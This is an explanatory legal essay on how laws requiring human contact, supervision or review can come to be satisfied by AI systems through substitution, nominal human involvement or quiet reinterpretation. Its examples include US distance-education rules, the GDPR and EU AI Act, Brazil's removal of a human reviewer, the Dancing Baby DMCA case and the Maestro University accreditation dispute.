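# When AI Comes to Satisfy Laws That Require Human Contact

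## What do laws mean when they require a person to take part?

A human-contact requirement is a legal rule that a person must interact, supervise, review, consult, decide or be reachable. Such rules govern teaching, medical care, insurance, public benefits, customer service and the making of regulations. Some are recent and aimed at software. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that the scholar Ben Green has compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions. Other rules were written before any machine could do the job, so their drafters had no reason to ask whether one might.

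In the United States, students can spend federal aid on an online college course only if it supports "regular and substantive interaction" with an instructor. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 600.2 Definitions*, defines an instructor as "an individual" who is responsible for delivering the course content and has the qualifications that the college's accreditor requires. (An accreditor is a body whose approval a college needs before its students can receive federal aid.) If a chatbot answers every question in a course, the students may not have had an instructor under this definition.

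The example resembles a real case. New America's *The AI College* (2026) describes a for-profit school, Maestro University, that replaced instructors with a chatbot, and alleges potential legal violations. *What is Maestro*, from Masterschool, the company behind the school, promises every student a personal AI tutor in place of lectures. The legal position is less clear, though, because according to Maestro University's 2026–2027 catalog, the university has faculty who act as mentors and coaches, and it takes no federal aid, so the condition attached to that aid does not directly apply. Maestro College in Dallas, a separate school with overlapping ownership, did point applicants to "eligible federal aid" on its *Student Information* page.

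### What the person has to do

Human-contact requirements fall into five types:

- Interact. An instructor teaches a student, or a clinician talks with a patient.
- Supervise. A person watches over work that others, or a machine, carry out, and can step in. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has a "direct supervision" rule under which a practitioner must be immediately available while others deliver a service.
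- Review or decide. Nothing takes effect until a person has looked at the case or made the choice. Only certain professionals may write a prescription, for instance, so software that recommends a drug still needs one of them to prescribe it.
- Consult. An agency asks the people affected for their views and considers the answers before it acts.
- Be reachable. A company or public office must produce a person when someone asks for one.

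One provision can combine several types of requirement. The federal definition for online courses calls for scheduled opportunities to interact, monitoring of each student's progress, and an instructor who responds "upon request by the student".

Supervising and deciding are easy to confuse because both involve a person in what a machine produces. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them by asking what happens when the person does nothing. If the law requires a person to decide, no decision is made without that person, whom Baum and Laux compare to a gate. An example is software that acts only after a person approves. If the law requires a person to supervise, the system continues by default, and the person is a switch that can stop or change it, as when software acts unless the person objects within thirty seconds.

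European Union law contains both gates, where a person must sign off on a decision, and switches, where a person can step in to stop the system. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", as requiring a gate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a switch for high-risk AI systems. Gates and switches fail in different ways. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if the person approves decisions with little thought. With a switch, the system can keep making decisions for months while nobody is watching.

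Legislatures have several reasons to require a person. A reviewer may catch errors. A named official gives the public someone to hold accountable. A decision-maker with discretion can depart from a general rule when a case does not fit it. Some people want another human being to judge them, as a matter of dignity. And a person on the telephone can help a caller whose problem matches none of the menu options. Crootof and colleagues count nine roles, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs, and observe that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind.

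### The five parts of a requirement

Any human-contact requirement has five parts: who must act, what they must do, to which matter, when, and how anyone proves it. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarizes work by the legal scholar Enqvist, who noted that the results of oversight vary with the choice of process, person and time. Those choices cover three of the parts, but many rules contain little about the other two, the act itself and the proof of it.

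When a Colorado government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects for individuals, state law requires those decisions to be subject to "meaningful human review". The law defines this as "review or oversight by one or more individuals" who have training and the authority to alter the decision.

The definition makes clear who must act by using the word "individuals". Without that word, an agency could have a second program check the first. Even with it, some of the protection comes from people's habit of reading the word to mean humans. Crootof and colleagues think that phrases such as "a person" or "an individual" probably mean a human being, but they add "at least at present".

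The definition allows either "review" or "oversight" and doesn't list anything the reviewer has to read. One reviewer might compare the two photographs, while another might see only a line of text and a percentage that software has prepared, and approve that. Both have the training and the authority, and both fit the definition's wording.

A law may require a person to take part only in decisions with legal effects. A search that adds a name to an investigator's list may then fall outside the law, although the list shapes everything that comes later. Crootof and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholars Binns and Veale that the GDPR has the same gap, because Article 22 applies to the last step in a chain of decisions and not to the automated steps before it. Whether a person takes part also depends on how one defines the task. In Crootof and colleagues' example, an elevator no longer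 has a human operator if the task is moving the car between floors, but every passenger is an operator if the task includes choosing the floor.

The Colorado definition also doesn't specify when a person must be involved, and Baum and Laux show how many options that can leave. A person can watch decisions as they happen, review the logs every week, or set limits before the system starts running. Only someone who can step in before a decision takes effect can change it for the individual concerned, but an agency could still describe a weekly review or setting limits in advance as "oversight".

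Proving that a person was involved is the hardest part, especially under rules about supervision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. A regulator can verify that ability no better than a client can. A supervisor who watches closely and rightly leaves a decision alone produces the same output as one who is absent. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the time spent on each file or whether the supervisor catches planted errors.

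A law's silence is not always a drafting error. A legislature cannot foresee every tool, and it may be content for software to do the reading as long as a person makes the choice. But where a provision leaves part of the requirement unspecified, someone other than the legislature will decide what it requires.

### Where a requirement lives

A legal requirement can be set or interpreted at several levels. It usually begins in a statute, which the legislature can change only by a vote. An agency then writes regulations under the statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. The agency may also issue guidance, its published reading of the law, which usually lacks the force of law and is much easier to issue or withdraw. Finally, auditors, inspectors, accreditors and courts enforce the requirement and settle which failures have consequences.

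Congress put the phrase "regular and substantive interaction" into the Higher Education Act in 2008 as a rule for online courses, and the Education Department at first only repeated it in its regulations. A fuller definition followed in July 2021. Colleges asked what it meant, and the department answered in October 2022, according to the University of Rochester's guidance for its staff. A college whose courses fail the test may have to repay federal student aid, according to the brief *Regular and Substantive Interaction*. Congress's phrase has not changed, but the department has twice added to what a college must know to follow it.

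Private accreditors can also widen or narrow what satisfies the rule without any change to the federal text, because the federal definition leaves instructors' qualifications to them and lets them approve further activities that count toward substantive interaction. The Education Department in turn regulates the accreditors. Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the department announced the final version of an overhaul of those regulations on October 29, 2026, with "no substantive changes" to its August draft.

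Enforcement can also leave the central legal question unanswered. On July 17, 2026, the Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC, 2026) ordered Maestro University, which is built around an AI tutor, to show why it should keep its accreditation. The order runs until January 2027. DEAC's letter focuses on the owner's record, misleading statements to students and compliance failures at Maestro College, whose own accreditor had decided three days earlier to revoke its accreditation, subject to appeal. DEAC also demands evidence for the claim that the university's tutoring technology "can outperform traditional universities". The letter does not address whether an AI tutor can serve as the instructor.

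### Substitution, nominal involvement and quiet reinterpretation

Substitution occurs when those who apply a rule count the AI system itself as the participant the rule requires. Suppose a licensing rule requires trainee electricians to discuss each unit of their course with "a tutor". A training company openly supplies a chatbot, and the licensing board's inspector marks the requirement as met, knowing that no human took part.

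Substitution can also be hidden. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be, and uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems that seem to involve human judgment but do not. If the trainees believe that their AI tutor is a retired electrician, they have no reason to complain to the board, and the board may never learn that there is anything to decide.

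Nominal involvement means that a person formally takes part but does not examine the matter or cannot change the result. Suppose the law requires a caseworker at a housing office to decide every application for help with rent. Software scores the applications and drafts the letters. The caseworker approves three hundred of them in a morning by pressing one button, and her account does not allow her to alter a score. She has neither the time to examine the applications nor the power to change the results. Either problem alone would make her involvement nominal, so it would remain nominal even if the office hired enough staff to give her time.

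European data protection authorities have tried to rule out token human involvement. Their guidance on the GDPR, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, treats involvement as fabricated when a person routinely applies a machine's decisions "without any actual influence on the result". The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Not all writers use "human in the loop" in that demanding sense. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues reserve it for people with meaningful influence over particular cases. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp decisions, because laws so often put people in that position without making sure they can do the job. Under the broader definition, a company that advertises a human in the loop has told its customers almost nothing. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI developers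 who offer human oversight as reassurance, with too little examination of what it involves. The vagueness may also leave the person in the loop with the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

Quiet reinterpretation happens when authorities change what they accept as meeting a rule, through guidance, practice or non-enforcement, while its text stays the same. Suppose a statute requires a hospital pharmacist to "check" every order for a high-risk drug. For years this means reading each order. Then the health department says in an FAQ that a pharmacist who approves the checking software's settings once a month has checked every order that passes through it. Most orders now reach the ward without a pharmacist seeing them, although the statute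 has not changed. If the legislature had amended the statute to allow this, the change would have been open, and legislators would have had to vote for it.

A reinterpretation can lead to substitution or to nominal involvement, depending on what the authority has agreed to accept. Guidance may also require more of a person than anyone had assumed. Non-enforcement is harder to classify. If the licensing board never inspects the electricians' course, the chatbot may teach there for years, but the board may just be short of inspectors. Calling that acceptance would require some sign that the board knew about the chatbot and was content to let it continue.

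## How can a rule come to be met by software while its words stay the same?

Suppose a state law from the 1980s requires a parole officer to "make contact" with every parolee once a month, and the legislature never changes that wording. Forty years later, a chatbot sends each parolee a few questions a month, and the state's inspectors count the exchange as contact. This can happen in at least six ways, and an agency can use several of them at once.

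### Six routes

The most direct way is for an agency to read an undefined term broadly. The statute doesn't define "contact", so the parole department publishes a memo defining it as any exchange through which the department learns how a parolee is doing. The chatbot then qualifies, even if the memo doesn't mention software. Many laws contain such terms. Mahoney and Thelen, political scientists who study how institutions change, give the example of unemployment benefits that go only to people who are "actively seeking work", a phrase that benefits officials have to interpret.

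Small steps can lead to the same result. The department first lets officers telephone instead of visiting. Next it allows video calls, which seem closer to a visit than phone calls do. (Medicare has taken a similar step by letting some practitioners supervise over live video.) Then it allows text messages that parolees can answer at any hour, since an officer still reads the answers. When the department later lets software write the messages and read the replies, it compares the change with the text messages rather than with the visit the legislature had in mind. Each comparison sounds reasonable, but the last step removes the officer, while the earlier ones changed only how the officer and parolee communicated.

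Inspectors can also end up checking log entries instead of the contact itself. An inspector cannot sit in on every conversation, so she reads the case-management system, where each entry shows "contact completed" and a date. When officers typed those entries, a person was stating that a conversation had happened. If a chatbot fills in the field after every exchange, the inspector sees the same entry. The form has no field for who made the contact, so the chatbot's exchanges can count without anyone having decided that they should.

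Or the officer stays and signs a monthly report that software has drafted on each parolee. Whether the officer's involvement is nominal then depends largely on the caseload her manager sets, since she can read forty reports a month but not six hundred.

Waivers and pilot schemes begin openly. The department might suspend visits during an epidemic, or try the chatbot in two counties for a year. These arrangements become a problem if the department later renews the waiver out of habit, or lays off the officers who used to make the visits, so that ending the pilot would cost more than continuing it.

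Finally, the department may not enforce the rule. Mahoney and Thelen note that workplace safety in the United States has varied widely between presidential administrations, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced the same laws. As with the electricians' course, a lack of enforcement amounts to acceptance only if the inspectors know about the chatbot.

| Route | Who decides | What record it leaves | Who could object |
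|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading in guidance | Agency officials and their lawyers | A memo or FAQ, if the agency publishes it | Anyone affected, but often only afterward, and in court only with proof of harm |
| Series of substitutes | A different official at each step | Separate permissions, none covering the whole distance | Officers and parolees, though no single step seems worth a fight |
| Logs as proof | Designers of the software and of the audit form | Thousands of entries, with little about what happened | Auditors, if they ask for transcripts |
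| Signature on software's work | Managers who set caseloads and access rights | A signature that looks like a careful reviewer's | The officer who signs, at some risk to her job |
| Waiver or pilot | An agency or legislature, under an express power | An order with terms and usually an end date | Legislators and the public, mostly at renewal |
| Non-enforcement | Whoever assigns the inspectors, or nobody | Almost none | Parolees, if they know the rule exists |

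A legislature that wants software to do the job can instead openly pass a deeming provision, a clause stating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, and defend it in a vote.

Agencies were changing in this way long before chatbots. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described large welfare agencies "quietly undergoing a fundamental change of character" as expert systems took over the work of case managers and adjudicating officers.

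### Drift and conversion

Political scientists developed a vocabulary for such changes while studying American social programs. Opponents had repealed very few of these programs since the 1970s, but Hacker (2004) argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that the programs protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced.

Hacker called the main cause drift, in which a policy's effects change because the world changes and nobody updates the policy. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the US minimum wage as a simple case. Congress never tied it to inflation, so it loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Conversion is more active, because people redirect an existing rule toward a purpose its makers did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but companies persuaded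 federal courts that union organizing was also "in restraint of trade" and used the law against unions.

People may prefer such methods to open repeal because repeal is harder to achieve. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005) discusses this argument, which Hacker made in a volume edited by Streeck and Thelen. The American system has so many veto points, places where an opponent can stop a proposal, that large open changes rarely get through. The same veto points protect a hidden change once it has happened. Hacker's example is a little-noticed clause in a 1974 pensions law that exempted health plans financed by employers themselves from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. A company that has built its staffing around a chatbot is in much the same position, since it needs no new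 law as long as the old one stays vague.

Drift fits AI well in one respect. For decades, a law that required "contact" guaranteed a human being because nothing else could hold the conversation, and that guarantee disappeared when the technology changed. Intent is harder to show. In their 2015 chapter, Hacker and his coauthors define drift as deliberately holding a policy in place while its context shifts, whereas Hacker's earlier article allows for inadvertent drift. Under the stricter definition, a critic who alleges drift has to find someone who blocked an update, which rules out a statute that no legislator has thought about since 1985.

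Conversion fits less well. A college that replaces its instructors with a chatbot still means to teach, so the rule's purpose may be the same even though software now does the teaching. Mahoney and Thelen's definition still covers this case, since it requires only that people interpret and apply an unchanged rule in new ways. But neither concept separates substitution from nominal involvement. In the parole example, a memo that accepts the chatbot and an officer who signs six hundred reports without reading them both leave the statute unchanged. They call for different remedies, because a court can strike down the memo, but the officer needs a smaller caseload.

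The theorists also disagree about when to expect conversion. Hacker expects it when formal change is difficult and administrators have wide discretion over the policy. Mahoney and Thelen expect it when the rule's defenders have little power to block change, reasoning that someone strong enough to stop an amendment can often stop a new reading too. For human-contact requirements, the answer probably depends on who controls how the rule is interpreted. If an agency can issue guidance alone, a deadlocked legislature makes reinterpretation more attractive, as Hacker would predict. If a professional board or a union has a say in how officials apply the rule, Mahoney and Thelen's account implies that reinterpretation is less likely.

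In *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, Gualdi and Ong (2025) applied the concepts of drift and conversion to an automated system in Peru. The system sorted households into "not poor", "poor" and "very poor" from data such as salaries, vehicles and electricity use. During the pandemic, the government used those categories to pay an emergency subsidy of 380 soles, about 110 dollars, to urban households in need. Many people who had just lost their income still counted as "not poor", and errors affected nearly 10 percent of recipients. Gualdi and Ong call this drift. For a later subsidy, officials started with the national registry, removed everyone with a formal job and paid the rest, which Gualdi and Ong call conversion.

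The evidence comes from interviews with six policymakers. The government also created new subsidies along the way, so it is debatable how far the rules stayed the same. The case did not involve a law that required a person. Its most useful finding for such laws is that the policy was hard to change because civil servants knew the system, many agencies depended on it, and a new policy would have meant rebuilding the software. A parole department that wanted to return to human officers after ten years of using chatbots might face the same difficulty.

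### Brazil removes "a natural person"

Brazil changed the words of its rule, which makes their effect easier to see. The country's data protection law of August 2018 let people ask for a review of decisions a computer had made about them without human involvement, and it required a natural person, meaning a human being, to carry out the review. Nazareno and Pinheiro, writing for the Chamber of Deputies, explained that the government removed the term "natural person" before the end of that year. It did so through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law at once but needs Congress's approval to last.

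When Congress turned the measure into an ordinary statute in 2019, it tried to restore the human reviewer by adding a paragraph to Article 20 under which only a natural person could do the review. The president vetoed that paragraph on July 8. The veto message, *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019*, lists the bodies that had recommended the veto: the ministries of the economy and of science and technology, the comptroller general and the central bank. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the main reason was that the requirement would make many companies' current business models unviable. Idec, a consumer institute, urged Congress to override the veto. An override needed the votes of at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, and on October 2, 2019, Congress let the veto stand.

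This was an open amendment rather than a quiet reinterpretation. The government gave a reason, its opponents knew what to oppose, and Congress voted. People still have the right to request "review" of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. Serpro, the federal government's own technology company, said in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019) that another machine could now do the reviewing.

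That answers who may review a decision but not what a review consists of. Suppose a bank's software has refused a loan. The bank might do no more than rerun the same program on the same data, which would normally produce the same refusal. It might first correct an error in the applicant's file, or use a separate system built to look for mistakes. It could also give the file to an employee, since the amended article doesn't forbid that. It is hard to argue that "review" implicitly requires a human, because that requirement was added to the text and removed twice. But this history is much weaker support for a bank that only reruns its program. The vetoed paragraph concerned who does the review, and a repetition that cannot find an error is hard to call a review of any kind.

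The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employee clicks to approve each refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant may then lose even the review by machine.

### A court suggests that an algorithm might "consider"

A federal appeals court in the United States once came close to accepting that software could meet a rule whose wording had not changed. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets a copyright holder send a notice to have material taken off a website. The sender must believe in good faith that the law does not authorize the use. Universal Music sent a notice against a home video that Stephanie Lenz had posted of a small child dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sued, arguing that the video was fair use, which permits some copying without a license.

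In September 2015 the Ninth Circuit ruled that copyright holders must consider fair use before they send a notice. The majority wrote that this consideration "need not be searching or intensive". Game Developer quotes the court as observing, "without passing judgment", that algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for companies with a great deal of content to process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its Dancing Baby Fair Use Decision* (2016) describes a process in which a program would make most of the decisions without any human involvement, and people would review only "the minimal remaining content a computer program does not cull".

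These remarks were dicta, comments that a court does not need for its decision and that do not bind later courts. A company that already used such software could still have cited them as the best available reading of "consider".

Both sides asked for a rehearing. Universal disputed Lenz's standing to sue, and Lenz argued that the ruling let copyright owners censor ordinary people's speech. On March 17, 2016, the court refused a rehearing but issued an amended opinion, which kept the duty to consider fair use and removed nearly two pages. According to Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown*, the removed text included both the "searching or intensive" line and the passage on algorithms.

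The amended opinion leaves open whether an algorithm can "consider" fair use, so the deletion should not be read as a ban. WilmerHale's account of the decision (2016) notes that the court also replaced a general statement about when a failure to consider fair use should go to trial with one limited to the facts before it. The court seems to have been removing what it did not need to decide. Whether an algorithm can consider fair use is a difficult question because the statute requires the sender to hold a belief, and if no employee has seen the video, it is unclear who holds it.

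So the episode led to no substitution. The suggestion lasted six months. It appeared in a signed public opinion that two parties with lawyers were reading closely, and a parole department's memo would rarely get that much attention.

### Where interpretation ends

There is a serious argument that none of this should cause alarm. Courts and agencies have always applied old words to new tools, and a duty to give notice "in writing" still applied after the typewriter arrived. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI's core problems resemble ones the law has long handled ("Fraud is still fraud") and that rules tailored to a technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats reinterpretation in response to technological change as one of the normal ways law stays current.

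This side can cite some good examples from history. Mahoney and Thelen recall that the short clause giving Congress power over interstate commerce came to support labor rights in the New Deal and civil rights laws in the 1960s. They also cite Robert Lieberman, who showed how officials, civil rights groups and courts turned a deliberately weak employment discrimination law into a strong one. Anyone who welcomes those results cannot object to a reading just because it is broad.

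A workable test is to state in a plain sentence what officials now accept, then compare it with the rule. If the sentence describes one way of doing what the rule requires, officials are simply interpreting the rule. "An officer may make contact by video" passes this test. "An instructor may be a computer program" fails because the federal definition of an instructor is "an individual". Accepting a program would make an exception to the rule, and only someone with the power to amend the rule should do that.

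The comparison can't settle the question when a rule doesn't specify who must act, as with "consider" in the DMCA and "review" in Brazil since the veto. For these rules, the test is whether a body that must give public reasons, and whose decisions an affected person can challenge, has decided that software is enough. If the Ninth Circuit had kept its passage on algorithms and relied on it to decide the case, that would have been interpretation, whether right or wrong. The parole department's log fails this part of the test because nobody made a decision.

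A body deciding whether a new practice satisfies a rule should argue for its view of the rule's purpose in its reasons. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish people who exploit the letter of a rule against its spirit from people who break the letter to preserve the spirit. Nearly every vendor will claim to be in the second group. A vendor might argue, for example, that its chatbot answers at midnight and a parole officer doesn't. Whether the legislature wanted that depends on why it required an officer, and Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers rarely explain why.

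This standard is hard to meet with informal guidance, which agencies value because it is quick. An agency can meet it by publishing a draft, answering comments and explaining why software does what the person was there to do. A court may then have to decide how much weight the agency's reading deserves. The department must also compare the new practice with the statute, not with last year's practice. If a law requires a parole officer to make contact, replacing text messages written by an officer with messages written by a program removes the only person the law names, even though the change looks small compared with the previous practice.

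## Can an AI tutor supply the contact with a teacher that education law requires?

Under US student-aid rules, an AI tutor cannot supply that contact. The rule for online courses requires a human instructor, and the Education Department said in 2020 that interaction with AI does not count. But the rule requires so little of the instructor that a college can comply while software does most of the teaching. Public schools follow other laws, which vary by state.

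### Distance courses and correspondence courses

Distance students used to receive their lessons by mail, post back their answers and wait for a mark. WCET (2022), a membership organization for digital learning in higher education, traces the present requirement for contact with a teacher to worries about fraud and consumer protection in correspondence education, and about the growth of distance education.

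Congress treats a remote course as distance education only if it includes regular and substantive interaction with an instructor. In a correspondence course, contact with the instructor is limited, and the student usually has to start it. A college cannot take part in the federal aid programs if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses or more than half of its students take them.

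An online course can't count as distance education if no instructor takes part, however good its technology is. This rules out a course with excellent videos and automatic quizzes. It also rules out one in which students talk to an AI tutor for three hours a day, even though that is very different from a correspondence course sent by mail.

### The audit of Western Governors University

For years the department had to enforce "regular and substantive interaction" without a full definition. The biggest test was an audit of Western Governors University (WGU), a nonprofit online university where students advance at their own pace by passing assessments. In September 2017 the department's inspector general concluded that 69 of the 102 courses in WGU's three largest programs did not provide the required interaction. More than half of the university's students had taken at least one of those courses,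 which put WGU over the limit. The inspector general recommended that the department recover about $713 million in student aid.

No AI was involved. WGU had divided the traditional professor's job among several groups of employees. Student mentors kept in regular touch with students about their progress, course mentors helped with the subject, and evaluators marked the work. The inspector general did not count the student mentors as instructors, because they neither taught the subject nor assessed students' knowledge of it. The employees who did count as instructors mostly waited for students to contact them.

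In January 2019 the department decided not to ask for the money. It cited the ambiguity of the law, the lack of clear guidance when WGU designed its courses, and the university's good faith. The department knew what the auditors had found and openly chose not to enforce the law, without ruling that a mentor is an instructor.

An AI-based college might divide work as WGU does. Software can explain accounting and mark exercises, but the college may prefer to have a human coach encourage discouraged students. The inspector general refused to count WGU's coaches toward the contact with a teacher that the law requires.

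### The 2020 definition

The department's fuller definition, published in 2020, is in section 600.2 of Title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires the instructor to be a qualified individual and sets separate tests for whether the contact is substantive and whether it is regular.

Interaction is substantive if it engages students in teaching, learning and assessment, and includes at least two of these five activities:

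- providing direct instruction
- assessing coursework or giving feedback on it
- providing information or answering questions about the course content
- leading a group discussion about the content
- another instructional activity that the accreditor has approved.

For the interaction to be regular, the college must offer students the opportunity for substantive interaction on a "predictable and scheduled basis" that suits the length and content of the course. It must also monitor each student's engagement and success, and make an instructor responsible for stepping in "promptly and proactively" when the monitoring shows a need or the student asks.

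WCET published a summary of the department's 2022 answers to colleges' questions. Direct instruction means live teaching, with the instructor and the student online at the same time, so a recorded lecture doesn't qualify. Scheduled office hours can count toward regular interaction even if no student comes. The department declined to give a number for how much discussion is enough or how quickly an instructor must respond, and said it would judge these questions case by case. WCET expected no further official guidance and thought some answers might come only when the department reviewed a particular college.

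### What the department said about AI

In the explanation it published with the 2020 rule, as quoted by WCET, the department wrote that only qualified individuals can fulfill the requirement. Interaction with AI or adaptive learning software counts as "academic engagement", a broader category in the same regulations, but "substantive interactions with machines" that involve no instructor do not meet the test for distance education. The department did not forbid colleges to use these tools, and suggested that the tools might improve contact between instructors and students.

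This explanation is a preamble, which agencies publish with each final rule to give their reasons and answer comments. The preamble isn't part of the regulation and doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a court can use it as evidence of what the department meant. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only when the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means.

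The statement on AI would therefore be fairly weak protection on its own, since a new administration could publish a letter taking the opposite view. But the regulation contains the word "individual", which courts ordinarily read as a human being. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual. The department would have to go through formal rulemaking to remove the word from the definition. Even then, the statute would require interaction between students and "the instructor", and the department's position in 2020 was that the statute itself rules out a machine.

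A college that openly names a chatbot as the instructor has a very weak case. The statement on AI is less helpful when a course uses both a chatbot and a human instructor, because it excludes interactions that "do not involve" an instructor, and the department did not explain how much involvement it meant.

### An eight-week course

Suppose a college offers an eight-week online accounting course to 120 students, who each hand in one exercise a week. An AI tutor marks all 960 exercises and answers questions day and night. The syllabus names a qualified instructor, but the instructor has no contact with the students. This course fails the federal test because the instructor performs none of the five activities.

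Now the college asks the instructor to spend two hours each week on the course, one teaching a live class and one leading a written discussion. She also contacts students who fall behind. Live teaching and group discussion are two of the five activities, and both follow a schedule. The course probably passes, even though the AI still marks every exercise and answers nearly every question. Apart from the calls to struggling students, the instructor has spent sixteen hours on the course, or eight minutes per student. The department might find that too little for the amount of content, but it has set no minimum.

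Cases are harder when the instructor and the software share one activity. Suppose the college drops the live class and relies on feedback as one of its two activities. Marking an exercise by hand takes ten minutes, so the instructor would need 160 hours for the whole course. If the AI drafts the comments and she spends two minutes reading each exercise and correcting the draft, she needs 32 hours. She is still assessing the students' work, and the definition does not require her to write every sentence herself.

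But she could approve each draft in five seconds and finish all 960 in eighty minutes. Her involvement would be nominal, since nobody can check an accounting exercise in five seconds. A college could still argue that it has met the rule because she is an individual, has the qualifications, and sends the feedback. The better argument is that she hasn't engaged the student in assessment, as the definition requires, because she doesn't know what the student wrote. However, an auditor could distinguish her from an instructor who spends two minutes on each draft only by checking when she opened and approved each exercise, or by looking at a record of her corrections.

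The college might go further and let the AI send comments without the instructor's approval, following a marking guide she wrote before the course began. It could argue that the feedback applies her judgment, but the department's answer about recorded lectures counts against this. A recording contains the instructor's own words, but it isn't direct instruction because she isn't there to respond. A comment that software writes from her guide contains less of her own work than a recording does. The comparison is imperfect, since feedback doesn't have to be live, but an instructor who never sees the exercise is hardly assessing it.

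Office hours raise a different problem, because an AI tutor may answer every student's questions before the instructor's weekly session, so that nobody comes. The department accepts scheduled hours as part of regular interaction whether or not students use them, because the regulation requires an opportunity. Before AI tutors, an instructor could expect some visitors, since confused students had few other places to get help. Now a college can offer the opportunity every week and produce almost no interaction. WCET reads the regulation as still requiring evidence that at least two of the five activities take place regularly. On that reading, an empty office hour helps show that interaction is scheduled but doesn't count as substantive interaction. The regulation's wording leaves some room to disagree, because it requires only that the opportunity for substantive interaction be regular.

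Monitoring is the clearest role for software. The regulation makes the college responsible for monitoring but doesn't require an instructor to do it, so an AI system can look for students who have stopped logging in or keep failing the same kind of exercise. An instructor must then step in to help. If the system detects a struggling student and sends an encouraging message itself, the college has monitored the student, but no instructor has stepped in. The college also depends on the software to identify who needs help, because an instructor will not call a student whom the system never flags.

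A student who asks an AI tutor "What is depreciation?" is probably happy with the tutor's answer. But "Can I speak to my instructor?" is the kind of request the regulation covers, and the college is in breach if the chatbot doesn't pass it on to an instructor. Many messages, such as "I still don't get this", will fall somewhere between the two, and a cautious college would pass those on as well.

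### Whether the rule should exclude AI tutors

Someone could object that eight minutes per student matter little when a good AI tutor might spend fifty hours with a student who would otherwise share one instructor with 119 others. If Congress wanted students to have someone to learn from, the chatbot seems to provide more of that than the instructor. The definition counts activities by a certain kind of person, and a course can meet it without anyone showing that its students learned accounting.

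But the history of correspondence courses suggests another purpose. Instructors cost money, and a college that needs them cannot easily enroll ten thousand students and collect their federal aid while giving them almost nothing. A chatbot, even a bad one, costs very little per student, so it would not impose the same limit. An instructor can also notice that the course itself is failing and report it to the accreditor. The weight of the objection depends on the main purpose of requiring an instructor. Better tutoring software weakens the case for the rule if that purpose is to help students learn, but does little to weaken it if the purpose is to protect students and public money, unless regulators find another way to stop colleges from selling empty courses.

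### What accreditors can change

The department confirmed in 2022 that it defers to accreditors on who qualifies as an instructor, including whether teaching assistants count, and on which activities can be added to the list of substantive ones.

An accreditor can't make a chatbot an instructor by setting qualifications that it meets, because an instructor must be an individual, and software isn't one even if it gets perfect scores on every accounting exam. Nor can the accreditor meet the requirement by approving "conversation with an AI tutor" as an additional activity, because the interaction must still be between students and an instructor.

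An accreditor could make the human role much smaller, though. It might approve "reviewing AI tutoring transcripts" as an instructional activity. An instructor who read a sample of conversations each week and commented on them would then have completed one of the two required activities. That could be useful teaching or a formality, depending on how many conversations the instructor reads and whether students receive the comments. An accreditor might also accept coaches with little knowledge of the subject as instructors. The inspector general's objection to WGU's student mentors would then be much weaker, because the accreditor would have declared such people qualified. Coaches would still have to perform two of the activities, but if software prepared the answers and feedback, a coach in an accounting course could do so without understanding accounting.

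The department's October 2026 overhaul of the accreditation rules, which Spitalniak reported, is therefore more likely to affect the use of AI tutors through accreditors' choices than through the word "individual". If changing accreditors becomes easier, for instance, a college that wants to rely on AI could look for one with looser requirements for instructors. An accreditor that wants to keep teachers in courses can instead require instructors to have a degree in the subject and to mark a share of the work themselves.

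### Maestro

The two schools that use the Maestro name come closest to testing these rules. DEAC (2026), which accredits Maestro University, wrote in a July 17 letter that on December 10, 2025, Maestro Education Group bought Bottega University, renamed it Maestro University and applied for it to join the federal aid programs. DEAC also wrote that the group owned 20 percent of Maestro College in Dallas.

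In what it calls an inside look at the university, New America reports potential legal violations, a pattern of policy failures and widespread frustration among students. Its central charge is that the school replaced its instructors with a chatbot, which would be a serious problem at a college that received federal aid. Maestro University was trying to become one, but on July 3, 2026, Maestro told DEAC that it was withdrawing the application. The department therefore never had to decide whether the university's courses met the federal definition.

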